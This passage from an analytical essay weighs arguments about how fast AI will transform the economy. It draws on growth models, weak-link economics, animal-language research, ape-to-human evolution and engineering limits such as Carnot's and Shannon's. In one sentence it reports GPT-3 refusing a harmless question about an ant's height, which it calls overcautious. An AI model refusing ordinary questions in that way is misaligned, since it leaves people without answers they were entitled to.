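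The word "most" in OpenAI's charter also covers a wide range. A system that did 51% of all work would meet that part of the definition and at best double output, while one that did 99% could multiply it a hundredfold.

The formula is a simplification. It assumes that every job needs its parts in fixed proportions, and that people put all the time they save into the remaining parts.

### Weak links and steady growth

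Economists make a similar argument about "weak links", tasks that hold back everything that depends on them. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) explains the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed and the quality of the other parts could not make up for it.

Weak links could explain why American income per person kept growing at about the same pace through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), reports that it has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, doubling every 35 years. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide which matrix to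 invert, even though the computer can invert it almost instantly. In the speed-up formula, s became enormous while f rose slowly.

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much breadth had contributed by asking what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over new tasks. They estimate that at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain) would have been lost by 2023. The figure falls to 57% if tasks are harder to substitute for one another than Jones and Tonetti assume, and it also depends on ChatGPT's estimates of automation. If it is even roughly right, most of the benefit of machines came from spreading to more tasks rather than from getting better at the ones they already did.

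They also work out what would happen if AI did some tasks perfectly and without limit:

gain = (1 / (1 − f))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here f is the share of the economy's costs that goes to those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula gives the same limit as Amdahl's law.

| What AI does without limit | Share of GDP | Gain if σ = 0.25 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
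|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the work that software does now | 2% | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive labour | 33% | 14% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which implies that automating all cognitive labour would raise output by about 18%. That seems very small for infinite productivity in a third of the economy. One reason is that the calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed, so the people whose work AI takes over do nothing else. If they moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise further. Amdahl's law gives a gain of 50% because it assumes the freed time is spent on those tasks.

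In these forecasts, automation spreads over time. If it continues at its historical pace, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth can accelerate until income becomes infinite in the model around 2060, but only after machines take over the last weak links. In the slower forecast, it makes no visible difference for 75 years whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or eventually lose them all. We therefore can't tell from today's growth figures whether AI will ever reach full breadth.

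Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about growth to economists taking weak links more seriously than AI researchers do. But part of the disagreement is about when automation will happen. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario from Jones and Tonetti. The predictions differ mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier. History can't settle the timing, since Jones and Tonetti already took their rates of automation from history. Their model shows how slow the effects would be if AI broadened like earlier machines, but it isn't evidence that AI will.

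Jones suggests another possible explanation for steady growth, which is that it might have slowed without inventions such as electricity and computers. In that case, AI may be the next invention that keeps growth at 2%. He calls this view pessimistic but possible. He still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Universal machines and separate fields

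One objection is that computers have been universal machines since the 1940s, able to run any program, and people kept finding new work for them as they spread. Amodei answers in a footnote that computers are general in a sense but can't, on their own, do the vast majority of what human minds do. Someone had to write a program for each task, and for many tasks, such as recognising a face, nobody knew how to write one.

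Narayanan and Kapoor describe the change since then as a "ladder of generality". Each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do something new. Early machines needed different hardware for each job, and later ones needed only a different program. Machine learning replaced much of the programming with examples, and a language model often needs only an instruction in ordinary words. On this account, AI continues a trend that computers began, which weakens the claim that AI is a different kind of technology. The argument from breadth can still hold, because a large enough fall in the effort per task would have the same effect on workers as a difference in kind.

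According to the law review site Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the climb to the higher rungs to be slow because it depends on real-world use. Narayanan's slides for the Knight First Amendment Institute paper give the example of self-driving cars, which took decades.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares the self-driving company Waymo, whose work goes back about 20 years, with Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of training. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, while Waymo had to test each stage on real roads. A chess program can play millions of games because the rules are exact and the result of each game is clear. Learning this way is much harder outside games, and Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) reported that researchers were struggling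 to apply such systems elsewhere.

Saying that 20 years is nearly 60,000 times as long as three hours exaggerates the gap, because the three hours were spent training a finished design and the 20 years developing one. Counting the decades that researchers had already spent on computer chess would make the two histories look much more alike. Even so, progress is quick where a computer can generate its own practice and check the results, and slow where every lesson has to be learned in the real world.

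This also limits Amodei's argument about filling gaps. A developer can produce thousands of pictures of hands in an afternoon and spot the ones with six fingers. Data on rare road accidents or the long-term effects of a medical treatment takes much longer to collect. Narayanan makes a related distinction between tasks limited by computing power, such as chess, and tasks limited by knowledge, such as medical research. A five-year clinical trial takes five years even if an AI designs it, so AI could cover all of medical research and still speed up parts of it very little.

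Narayanan answers the fourth step of the argument, the claim that AI could also do the new jobs. He predicts that most human work will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. He compares this to the Industrial Revolution, which also redefined nearly all work.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, questions whether this is consistent with an interview in which Narayanan imagined chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. The post argues that a system able to make those decisions would have to think much as people do, and just as generally. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such complaints by saying they mean only that we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies.

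That reply explains the word "normal" but does not solve the problem with the new jobs. If an AI can run a company, it can probably also check another AI's work. People might still supervise because the law requires it or because they don't want to give it up, but those are choices about who should be in charge. Earlier recoveries did not depend on such choices, because the machines of the time could not do the new work.

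### Uneven abilities

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think there is no single scale on which to rank a person and an AI. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and there are countless possible goals and environments, with no correct way to weight them. They therefore reject the view, usually assumed by people who argue from AI's breadth, that AI is rising through human levels of ability until it passes the top.

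Some researchers call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines strengths and weaknesses in ways people don't. It can absorb vast amounts of text and still make mistakes that hardly any person would, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. They think AI still struggles to interpret everyday scenes reliably and to do delicate physical work. People have odd gaps too. We fall for optical illusions, and we can't work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

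We can't infer much about an AI's breadth from one foolish mistake or one brilliant test result. A person who passes a law exam can almost certainly follow a conversation and find the way to the office, so we have learned to infer those abilities from the exam. We have no basis for that inference with AI, so we need to test each ability separately.

The philosophers' objection also affects f in the speed-up formula, because the share of human activities that AI covers depends on how we count activities. Jones and Tonetti avoid this problem by weighting tasks by what they cost. That suits a question about the economy, but the weights change as machines improve, because the tasks machines take over get cheaper and the tasks they can't do become a larger share of what we pay for. This is why information technology still accounts for only a few per cent of American output, despite everything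 computers now do.

Amodei concedes that AI's profile differs from a person's, but he says the models are advancing fairly uniformly in every dimension, so the unevenness may not matter in the end. If he is right, AI's weak areas will catch up later. A field in which AI's time horizon is a hundredth of its time horizon in software needs 6.6 doublings to reach software's present level. That would take about four years at one doubling every seven months, or two years at the latest rate of one every 3.6 months. But if a weak area improves slowly or not at all, the speed-up formula applies, and that area limits the gain from everything else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep an advantage somewhere for as long as AI's architecture differs from ours, though they don't claim that anyone will pay us for it.

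AI's unevenness is a bigger problem for Amodei's ladder of ability. The ladder describes what happened within programming quite well, but it is doubtful across occupations, because the work that is hardest for AI is not the work that requires the most education. An electrician's job may be safer than a financial analyst's. If so, AI would not simply displace people from the least able upwards, and his fear of an underclass defined by low intellectual ability would need a different basis.

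### How much AI covers so far

Coverage is deepest in mathematics and programming. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and AI has since found proofs that the best mathematicians had failed to find. A computer can check much of the work in both fields, which makes it easier for models to practise. Even in these fields, coverage is incomplete. Amodei distinguishes writing all of the code from doing a software engineer's whole job, which includes testing, managing computing resources and improving a product over time. METR's tests also show that models remain weak at tasks that depend on judgement, which a computer can't easily score.

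Jones and Tonetti mention AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of AI automating part of biological research. AlphaFold is specialised, so we can infer little from its success about the breadth of any one model. But it makes no difference to a worker whether one system can do every job or a thousand systems can each do one. The cost to companies of building the next system matters instead, and general-purpose models are lowering it.

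Forecasts based on AI's breadth have the longest record in medicine. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do better within five years. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones explains this with weak links. Radiologists do more than read scans, and automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise wages for the remaining tasks. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers because AI may take over their whole job.

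Narayanan doubts this explanation because the continuing demand for radiologists doesn't seem to come from any identified ability at which they outperform AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. The evidence so far fits both explanations, but they lead to different forecasts. If Jones is right, radiologists are safe only until AI learns the remaining tasks, whereas Narayanan's view implies that AI could match all their abilities without replacing them, because something else protects them, perhaps the need for someone to take responsibility.

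The evidence on everyday advice is mostly anecdotal. Amodei reports that many people find it easier to discuss their problems with AI than with a therapist, because AI is more patient. He also says that his sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy, found that Claude had a better bedside manner than her doctors and diagnosed the problem better. This is a single case, reported by the head of the company that makes Claude. Patience and availability are real advantages, but people can feel better after a conversation without having received good advice.

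AI covers physical and in-person work the least. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some of this work for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. Amodei thinks physical work will protect workers from AI only briefly, because machines already do much of it and AI can help design better robots and then control them. Self-driving cars show that AI can learn a difficult physical job, but this first one took 20 years. Jones and Tonetti treat about half of all pay as pay for cognitive work. If AI did that half instantly and robots improved no faster than before, Amdahl's law implies that total output would at most double.

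## Testing the comparison with a species that learns to talk

The comparisons so far have set AI beside machines, and beside the horses that some of those machines replaced. Some people think these are the wrong cases, because neither machines nor horses could talk. Their argument has four steps:

1. No other species has ever held a conversation at a human level.
2. If one began to do so within a few years, nobody would use the history of tools to predict what it would do next.
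3. AI has begun to do so within a few years.
4. The history of tools is therefore a poor guide to AI.

Several writers have published parts of this argument. *Large Language models and the reverse turing test* (Sejnowski, 2022) tells a joke about a driver who stops at a farm to see a talking dog. The dog says it was a spy for the CIA. The astonished driver asks why the dog costs only ten dollars, and the owner explains that it is lying and has never left the farm. Sejnowski, a neuroscientist, asks whether large language models are talking dogs like this one. He also writes that it was "as if a space alien suddenly appeared that could communicate with us".

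The philosopher Tobias Rees argued more broadly in *Non-Human Words* (Rees, 2022) that OpenAI's GPT-3 had undone the exclusive link between humans and words. He traces the modern form of that link to René Descartes, who observed in the 1630s that magpies and parrots can pronounce words but can't show that they think what they are saying. Descartes grouped machines with animals, apart from humans, but Rees thinks a machine with words doesn't fit in either group.

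Lvovsky gives a later version in *The Speaking Kind; or Return of the Pharmakon*. He writes that until November 2022, anything that answered us fluently was a person, so we learned to treat fluent speakers as people. He thinks language was the last ability that set humans apart, and that no animal has ever acquired it.

### What trained animals have achieved

Researchers have been trying to teach language to other species for about a century. *A Longitudinal Assessment of Vocabulary Retention in Symbol-Competent Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* recounts that the chimpanzees people raised at home in early experiments never learned to speak, partly because of their anatomy. Later researchers gave apes other ways to communicate.

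Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. According to *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes* (Schoenemann, 2022), double-blind tests showed that she knew what her signs meant, but her strings were often only two signs long. She once signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She may have been inventing a name for it, as admirers thought, or simply naming the bird and the water. Another chimpanzee, Sarah, used tokens instead of signs. Her token for an apple was blue, yet when researchers asked her what colour an apple was, she chose the token for red. She seems to have understood that the token stood for the fruit.

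The psychologist Herbert Terrace ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Terrace recalls that Nim's teachers recorded more than 20,000 sequences of signs over 27 months, which he first took as strong evidence that Nim could make sentences. Some signs, such as "more", tended to appear in a particular position, as words do in a language with grammar. Terrace changed his mind after watching videotapes. In *Can an ape create a sentence?* (1979), he and his colleagues reported that Nim's teachers had prompted most of his utterances by signing to him just before, and that he interrupted them far more than a child interrupts an adult. His utterances averaged 1.5 signs, according to *Apes and Human Language*. One string had 16 signs, but it only repeated "give", "orange", "me" and "eat" in various orders before ending with "you".

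The strongest evidence for grammar comes from Kanzi, a bonobo who heard spoken English from an early age and answered by pointing to symbols. In a 1993 study, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave him 660 spoken commands, many deliberately odd, such as to put pine needles in the refrigerator. The 20 pairs of commands that differed mainly in word order were the most informative. Kanzi had to understand the order as well as the words to tell "Pour the Coke in the lemonade" from "Pour the lemonade in the Coke".

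By Schoenemann's count, Kanzi got both commands right in 14 of the 20 pairs. If he had known the words but guessed the order, he would have had about a half chance on each command, and would have got both right in about five pairs. His chance of getting at least 14 would have been about one in 34,000. Some of the people present could have given him hints, but in 16 pairs the experimenter stood behind a one-way mirror and everyone else wore headphones playing loud music. Kanzi got both commands right in ten of those pairs, and the chance of guessing at least ten was about one in 600.

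The scoring is open to dispute. In five of those ten pairs, the original researchers had repeated or reworded one of the commands, or had marked one of Kanzi's responses as only partly correct. The psychologist Clive Wynne called their scoring too generous and concluded that "Kanzi just doesn't get it". Schoenemann replies that what matters is the type of mistake, and that Kanzi seldom reversed the order. His case is persuasive for this one rule of English, but he doesn't claim that Kanzi had a full human grasp of grammar.

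A parrot called Alex could pronounce words, which no ape could do, but critics said that rewards had simply trained him to make the right choices. More recently, thousands of owners have bought their dogs buttons that play a recorded word when pressed. *Soundboard-trained dogs produce non-accidental, non-random and non-imitative two-button combinations* (Bastos, Houghton and colleagues, 2024) analysed 194,901 uses of these buttons by 152 dogs. About 71% involved a single button. Some pairs, such as food and play, occurred together more often than chance would predict, so the dogs were not pressing at random. But the analysis ignored the order of the presses, and it relied on owners to report dull presses as faithfully as interesting ones.

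In a companion experiment, a researcher pressed buttons without knowing which words they played, while the owner sat nearby in a sleep mask and headphones. *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses?* (Bastos, Evenson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the dogs responded appropriately to words for playing and going outside. *The Dogs That Speak*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, adds that they did not do so for food. It also describes a Hungarian experiment in which dogs who were unusually good with words recognised about 70% fewer of them through a popular brand of button than from a live speaker. Both results could be right if dogs learn where a button is and what happens after someone presses it. Employees and consultants of the company that makes those buttons co-wrote the two American studies.

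The main obstacle for animals has been learning to combine words freely into new meanings, which they have not done. They have had less trouble with vocabulary. Kanzi's board had 395 symbols, according to *Bo-NO-bouba-kiki*, and a few gifted dogs have learned names for hundreds or even thousands of objects. Even defenders of the ape research make modest claims. Patkowski quotes three who wrote in 2011 that bonobos and chimpanzees have the foundation for roughly what a child does in its second year. Decades of teaching have taken other species to about the level of a toddler, and any system that can discuss a tax return is far beyond that, so the first step of the argument is well supported.

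### How listeners supply the meaning

The history of talking animals also gives a reason to doubt the third step. In 1904, crowds in Berlin watched a horse called Clever Hans answer questions by tapping his hoof. He could apparently add, tell the time and pick out the composer of a melody. An official commission found no fraud. Then Oskar Pfungst worked out that Hans had learned to watch his questioners, who knew the answers and whose bodies relaxed or tensed very slightly when he reached the right number of taps.

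People can also supply the meaning after a dog presses the buttons. During the American wildfires of 2020, a dog called Bunny looked out of the window and pressed "is" and "went", and later "ouch". Her owner concluded that Bunny meant the smoke had hurt and was now clearing. *Talking Dogs* describes a video in which a dog presses "mad" and the trainer says the dog is upset about a broken pool. Nothing in the dog's posture suggests anger, so viewers have to rely on the trainer's explanation.

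Computers produced the same effect long before language models. In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a chat program that imitated a psychiatrist by turning people's statements back into questions. It had almost no knowledge, but people felt it understood them.

Sejnowski suspects that something similar happens with language models. He compares three interviews that led to very different conclusions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, thought Google's model LaMDA understood social concepts. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked GPT-3 nonsensical questions, got nonsensical answers and called it clueless. The Google engineer Blake Lemoine opened by assuming that LaMDA wanted more people to know it was sentient, and decided that it was. Sejnowski's mirror hypothesis is that each man saw a reflection of his own intelligence and beliefs. He calls this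 a reverse Turing test, because the conversation tests the person.

He tried a small experiment to support it. He asked GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge had been moved across Egypt for the second time, and it answered 1978. When he told the model beforehand to answer "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions, it did so, and it still gave the right city for the 1992 Olympics. So the model could tell the questions apart but had answered the nonsensical one as if it made sense. A few questions can't show how reliably it did this. In another trial, it dismissed a question about the height of an ant because ants vary in size, which is overcautious.

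Sejnowski also proposed a proper test, in which judges would rate the intelligence of many interviewers and of the models they interviewed. If the hypothesis is right, the two sets of ratings should correlate. But a strong correlation would not show that the model contributed nothing, because a knowledgeable person also gives better answers to a good interviewer.

A better test removes the interviewer's influence, as researchers did with Kanzi. We can give the model a problem whose answer the questioner doesn't know and let a computer check the result. Clever Hans would have failed such a test. AI has passed them, most clearly by finding mathematical proofs that the best mathematicians had failed to find. METR's software tasks are also scored automatically, and every model gets the same tasks, so newer models can't be doing better because of a cleverer interviewer.

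The checked results answer the charge that the ability is an illusion, but they are no longer evidence from conversation. They would be just as impressive if the model could produce only computer code. The analogy is persuasive because of the experience of talking with something that isn't human, and that is where our judgement is least reliable. Sejnowski says the dog was remarkable because it talked at all, not because what it said was intelligent. To support a claim about the progress of AI, we need evidence that what the model produces is intelligent.

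### Language learned from people

A talking dog or an alien would surprise us partly because it would bring its own point of view. A language model, by contrast, gets its language from us, along with much of what it seems to know about the world. Lvovsky calls it a mirror made of human writing, in which no word or turn of thought comes from outside human experience.

Inheriting human knowledge helps explain why a species that learns to talk could progress rapidly. People took thousands of years to work out what is in a library, but a newcomer can learn it much faster. How quickly the newcomer catches up with its teachers is therefore weak evidence of how quickly it will learn afterwards.

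But learning language from people is still an achievement. Kanzi and Nim also spent years surrounded by human language, and they learned only a little of it. Sejnowski adds that models train on far more text than they could memorise, so they can't just repeat it and have to extract patterns that also work for new sentences. The reasoning models that followed ChatGPT also learn from their own successful attempts at problems, so some of their recent progress doesn't come directly from human text.

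The linguist Emily Bender objects that models don't have language. As Rees explains her view, meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, and a model trained only on text has only the words. She and her colleagues called such a model a "stochastic parrot", by which they meant that it strings words together according to how often they occur together. Rees replies that her objection relies on the idea that only humans can give things meaning, and that this idea is only a few centuries old.

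The age of the picture doesn't tell us whether it is correct, so Rees's reply is incomplete. The dispute matters less for the pace of AI than for the analogy. A program can work even if its author didn't understand it, so AI's capability could still be rising very fast if Bender is right. But in that case we would not be talking with anyone new, and the comparison with a species would be misleading.

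The comparison also fails in the opposite direction. When we hear an animal talk, we can assume it also sees, moves and looks after itself. A language model learned to talk first and may not have many of those other abilities. As we saw with exams, a model that succeeds at one task may lack abilities that a person who succeeded at it would have.

### What the comparison says about pace

If AI can converse at a human level, whether it began to do so "within a few years" depends on the starting date. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer but 56 years after Weizenbaum's paper on ELIZA. Researchers tried to build talking machines and to teach apes to talk over much the same period, and they succeeded only with the machines. One reason is that they could keep redesigning the machines but not the apes' brains.

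A species is a poor model of something that improves quickly. If dolphins started talking tomorrow, the next generation would probably be about as clever as this one. AI companies replace their models within months. The comparison makes AI's arrival seem more sudden than it was and leaves out the improvement since.

Starting to talk is also a single event, so it has no growth rate. Steady progress can produce a sudden result, as it did when aeroplanes became able to cross the Atlantic. Something similar may have happened with conversation. The public saw a sudden change when ChatGPT was released, but METR's original trend in time horizons rose steadily through that period.

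The second step of the argument has a different weakness. If another species began to talk, people would probably not consult the history of the steam engine, but they would still need a reference class, meaning a set of past cases to forecast from. Rejecting one reference class doesn't supply a better one, and without one we have no basis for saying whether events will be faster or slower.

Even people who stress the novelty of talking machines look for a precedent among technologies. Lvovsky says the only comparable case is the invention of writing, although writing can't answer back. Rees, in *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, hopes that AI will change human thought as much as writing did. He says writing changed thought gradually in ancient Greece, between the time of Homer and the classical period. If writing is the best precedent, AI's effects could be profound, but the precedent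 gives no reason to expect them soon.

One version of the species comparison produces a rate. The economist Robin Hanson groups the appearance of humans with three other events that made growth much faster: the first animal brains about 600 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He used the intervals between these events and the size of each acceleration to predict that another transition might come within a century, take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to month, compared with about every 15 years now. But four cases spread over 600 million years are a weak basis for such an exact forecast. Hanson also puts the human species and the factory in the same class, contrary to the talking-species argument that they shouldn't be grouped together.

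The argument is weaker still for adoption. A species that could talk would be easy to consult, but it would still need permission to practise medicine, and employers would have to reorganise work around it. AI can already talk, but it assists with only a small share of work hours.

The comparison does give a reason to be less certain about forecasts based on electricity or computers. AI is the first tool in recorded history that doesn't need a person to do the talking, so anyone who forecasts its effects from older tools has to explain why that difference won't matter for the effect in question. The comparison doesn't support Amodei's word "faster", which needs the kind of measured rates described earlier.

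### From apes to humans

A related argument is based on the one species that did learn to talk. Humans and chimpanzees shared a common ancestor a few million years ago. Their brains still have much in common, but humans have been to the Moon and chimpanzees depend on us for their survival. If a modest change in brains brought such a large gain in power, a modest change in AI might do the same.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, developed this case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, but he thinks most of the difference lies in how the brains work. Evolution can change the size of an organ fairly quickly, so he argues that humans would have appeared much sooner if enlarging an early ancestor's brain had been enough.

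Yudkowsky then considers what happened as brains became more efficient. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If our ancestors had already been clever enough for their way of life, a more efficient design would have let them manage with a smaller brain and use the energy for other things, such as their immune systems. Their brains grew instead, so better design must have made extra brain more worthwhile, just as cheaper light can lead people to spend more on lighting. Yudkowsky concludes that returns on intelligence did not fall sharply on the way from apes to humans, and that large gains did not require enormous increases in brain size.

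He admits that this gives almost no numbers. It also doesn't show that the gain was quick by AI standards. A fourfold increase over five million years is one doubling every 2.5 million years. Hanson dates the first humans to about two million years ago and farming to 10,000 years ago, so about 99.5% of the human period came before farming. The change in brains may have made modern technology possible, but most of the gain in power came long afterwards.

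Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered the argument in 2018, according to *Changing selection pressures argument* on Issa Rice's wiki. He argued that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to produce technology, because a chimpanzee's survival depends very little on the abilities that later made humans powerful, such as building on other people's discoveries. Evolution may therefore have passed over simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities. Once the abilities began to help our ancestors survive, progress could be abrupt.

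AI developers are in a different position because they want useful systems from the start. If a simple change would make a model much more useful, they have a strong incentive to look for it now. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to rise without a sudden leap, but he still forecasts much faster progress than most people do, as Richard Ngo points out in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020).

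Ngo finds the reply plausible but not fully convincing. He roughly estimates a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that people will keep finding all the simple, powerful changes to AI. He points out that researchers neglected neural networks for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, so people can overlook good ideas too. Developers also shape a model's abilities only indirectly, through a training process whose results may not be quite what they wanted.

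He also describes how a small improvement could have had a large effect on culture. Suppose each generation copies a skill from the last with probability p, and the skill dies out the first time someone fails to copy it. On average, it lasts for

1 / (1 − p)

generations, counting the one that invented it. At 90% accuracy it lasts ten generations, at 95% it lasts 20, and at 99% it lasts 100. A species that slowly became better at copying would find that its skills suddenly lasted long enough to build on. This is the same arithmetic that turns small gains in accuracy per step into much longer time horizons for AI.

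The record so far is closer to what Christiano expected. The image-recognition system AlexNet was only a few years ahead of trend, and time horizons have risen steeply but without a clear break. This record covers only abilities that researchers have measured, and a leap could still come later.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* gives another reason why the human leap may not recur. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned in its lifetime was lost when it died, and evolution could improve only the starting point for the next generation. When people began to pass on what they had learned, they could use a huge amount of learning that had previously been wasted. Developers don't build AI by training a model for billions of steps, deleting it and making one small change to its successor, so AI has no similar source of wasted learning to draw on.

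AI may still have a smaller leap ahead. Rees notes that today's systems can't revise what they have learned once their training is over. If millions of copies of a model could keep and share what they learned at work, the gain might resemble what people got from culture. But nobody knows how large it would be, and we aren't sure what caused the human leap. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* warns against assuming that a trait humans have now was the cause. For example, wolves and chihuahuas differ in loyalty today, but that doesn't mean chihuahuas descend from unusually loyal wolves.

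### A step that happens only once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that the analogy is deceptive. He says two things separate us from chimpanzees: language that can express complex ideas, and technology that each generation improves. In both cases, humans went from nothing to something. An AI might predict the movements of the planets more accurately than we do, but that would be a much smaller change than going from no physics to physics. He adds that the leap took thousands of years and came mostly from people learning from each other, not from changes in individual minds. An early human had roughly our potential to learn mathematics but nobody to learn it from.

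Yudkowsky had already considered this objection. He accepts that some of our advantage comes from our numbers and our ability to communicate, not just from better brains. But he asks how far past the threshold we are. Speech is a slow and unreliable way to pass on a skill. Teachers spend years giving students part of what they know, whereas an AI can copy itself completely. If people are only 1% of the way from no sharing of knowledge to perfect sharing, there may be much more to gain.

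He answers that the first 1% could be worth more than the remaining 99%, since a few beings who can build on each other's work may outdo any number who can't. The printing press is a useful test of this because people could already write, and printing only made an existing ability cheaper. Yet Yudkowsky suggests that it did more for civilisation than speech or writing had. If so, Vinding is wrong to assume that later improvements must matter less than the first step. But the printing press took centuries to have its full effect, so it is better evidence that AI could bring large gains than that it will bring them abruptly.

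Vinding also questions how quickly AI will pass through the range of human ability. Computers could beat a beginner at chess in the 1950s but did not defeat the world champion until 1997, when they had about a million times as much computing power. This is a good reason not to treat all people as nearly equal in skill. However, those 40 years depended on how fast computers were improving as well as on the skill gap between players. AI's rise through human skill levels in programming took about four years.

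### Ranking species by intelligence

Both versions of the comparison tend to rely on a scale that places animals below people and future AI above them. Vinding describes a typical one, with rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, an average person at 98 and Einstein at 100. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such scales. Like Chilson and Schwitzgebel, they doubt that anyone can measure intelligence along a single line, but they also think intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. They say we should look at power to understand AI's effects, and they define power as the ability to modify one's environment.

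The AI Futures Project answers the first point with a satirical 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues. *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* uses the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a person. For example, it argues that size is meaningless because whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a human depends on whether we compare length, weight or volume. Yet a jumbo jet is obviously larger than a person. Similarly, the forecasters say, we may not be able to rank Mozart against Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

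They are right that a vague scale can still have clear extremes, and that an AI could be far enough ahead of us for the details not to matter. But the joke works because it depends only on which of two things is larger. To judge pace, we also need to know how much larger, and how long the growth took. We can measure a jet in metres or kilograms, but there is no such unit for the distance from a tree shrew to Mozart, so we can't tell from a ranking of species whether AI is moving along it quickly.

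The question of power is harder. Human history largely supports Narayanan and Kapoor. People 10,000 years ago had brains much like ours, but we can do vastly more because we have inherited their tools, knowledge and institutions. Even today, a clever person alone in a forest has little power. If AI gains power in the same way, through tools and institutions that people have to build and agree to use, then the history of technology is still relevant.

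But chimpanzees have had as much time as we have, and Yudkowsky doubts that they would understand linear algebra in a million years, even if they could share everything they knew. Accumulated knowledge helps only a mind that can understand it. AI also starts with access to most of what people have written down, so it doesn't have to repeat the long period between the first human brains and the first farms. How much time this saves depends, as in medical research, on how much AI still has to learn by experiment.

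## Extrapolating a curve whose ceiling is unknown

A forecast of AI progress has to assume something about how far AI can improve, however fast it has improved so far. Extending a growth rate works until a technology nears its ceiling, the highest level that a measure of its performance can reach. A ceiling would limit how long the present pace of AI progress can last, but it would not make Amodei's claim false, because the claim is about that pace. For several older technologies, people could calculate the ceiling long before the technology came near it.

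### Limits that engineers could calculate

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that no engine that runs on heat can exceed a certain efficiency, however well people build it. Physicists later wrote the limit in this form:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature / hot temperature)

Both temperatures are in kelvin, which count from absolute zero. An engine that takes in steam at 100°C (373 K) and releases heat at 20°C (293 K) can turn at most 21% of the heat into work. With steam at 600°C, the limit is 66%. Carnot's work came 112 years after Newcomen's engine, but the engines of his day were still far below the limit. Engineers could work out how much more efficient their engines could get, and see that hotter steam would raise the limit.

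Newcomen's engine turned roughly half a per cent of its heat into work, so even with a limit of 66%, the efficiency of steam engines could double only about seven times. AI's time horizon doubled almost five times between March 2025 and November 2026. Efficiency can never pass 100%, so that of steam engines could not have kept doubling at AI's pace for more than a few years.

Lighting has a similar limit. One watt of green light, at the wavelength our eyes see best, is 683 lumens, so no lamp can produce more than 683 lumens per watt. The practical limit for white light is between 300 and 400, because it includes colours we see less well. Scientists agreed on a standard curve for the eye's sensitivity in 1924, 45 years after Edison's bulb but decades before any lamp came close to the limit. Even the compact fluorescent lamp of 1992 reached only a tenth of the maximum. Anyone extending the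 earlier gain of 3% a year from 1992 could have calculated that it had to end by about 2070. The price of light could keep falling after that, because electricity and lamps could still get cheaper.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon published a limit for communication in 1948, about a decade before the first commercial modems:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the most bits per second that a channel can carry reliably, B is the range of frequencies it carries, in hertz, and S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise's. A good telephone line carries a range of about 3,100 hertz, with a signal about 3,000 times as powerful as the noise, so Shannon's formula gives a limit of about 36,000 bits per second. Modems went from 300 bits per second in the 1960s to 33,600 in the 1990s, which left almost no room for improvement. That limit would have been a poor forecast for home internet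 speeds, which kept rising because companies started using a much wider range of frequencies and later replaced the wires with glass fibre.

Airliners cruised at about 200 miles an hour in 1936 and about 600 in 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. If speed had kept tripling every 22 years, they would now fly at about 18,000 miles an hour, roughly as fast as a satellite in low orbit. Instead, most still cruise at a little under 600.

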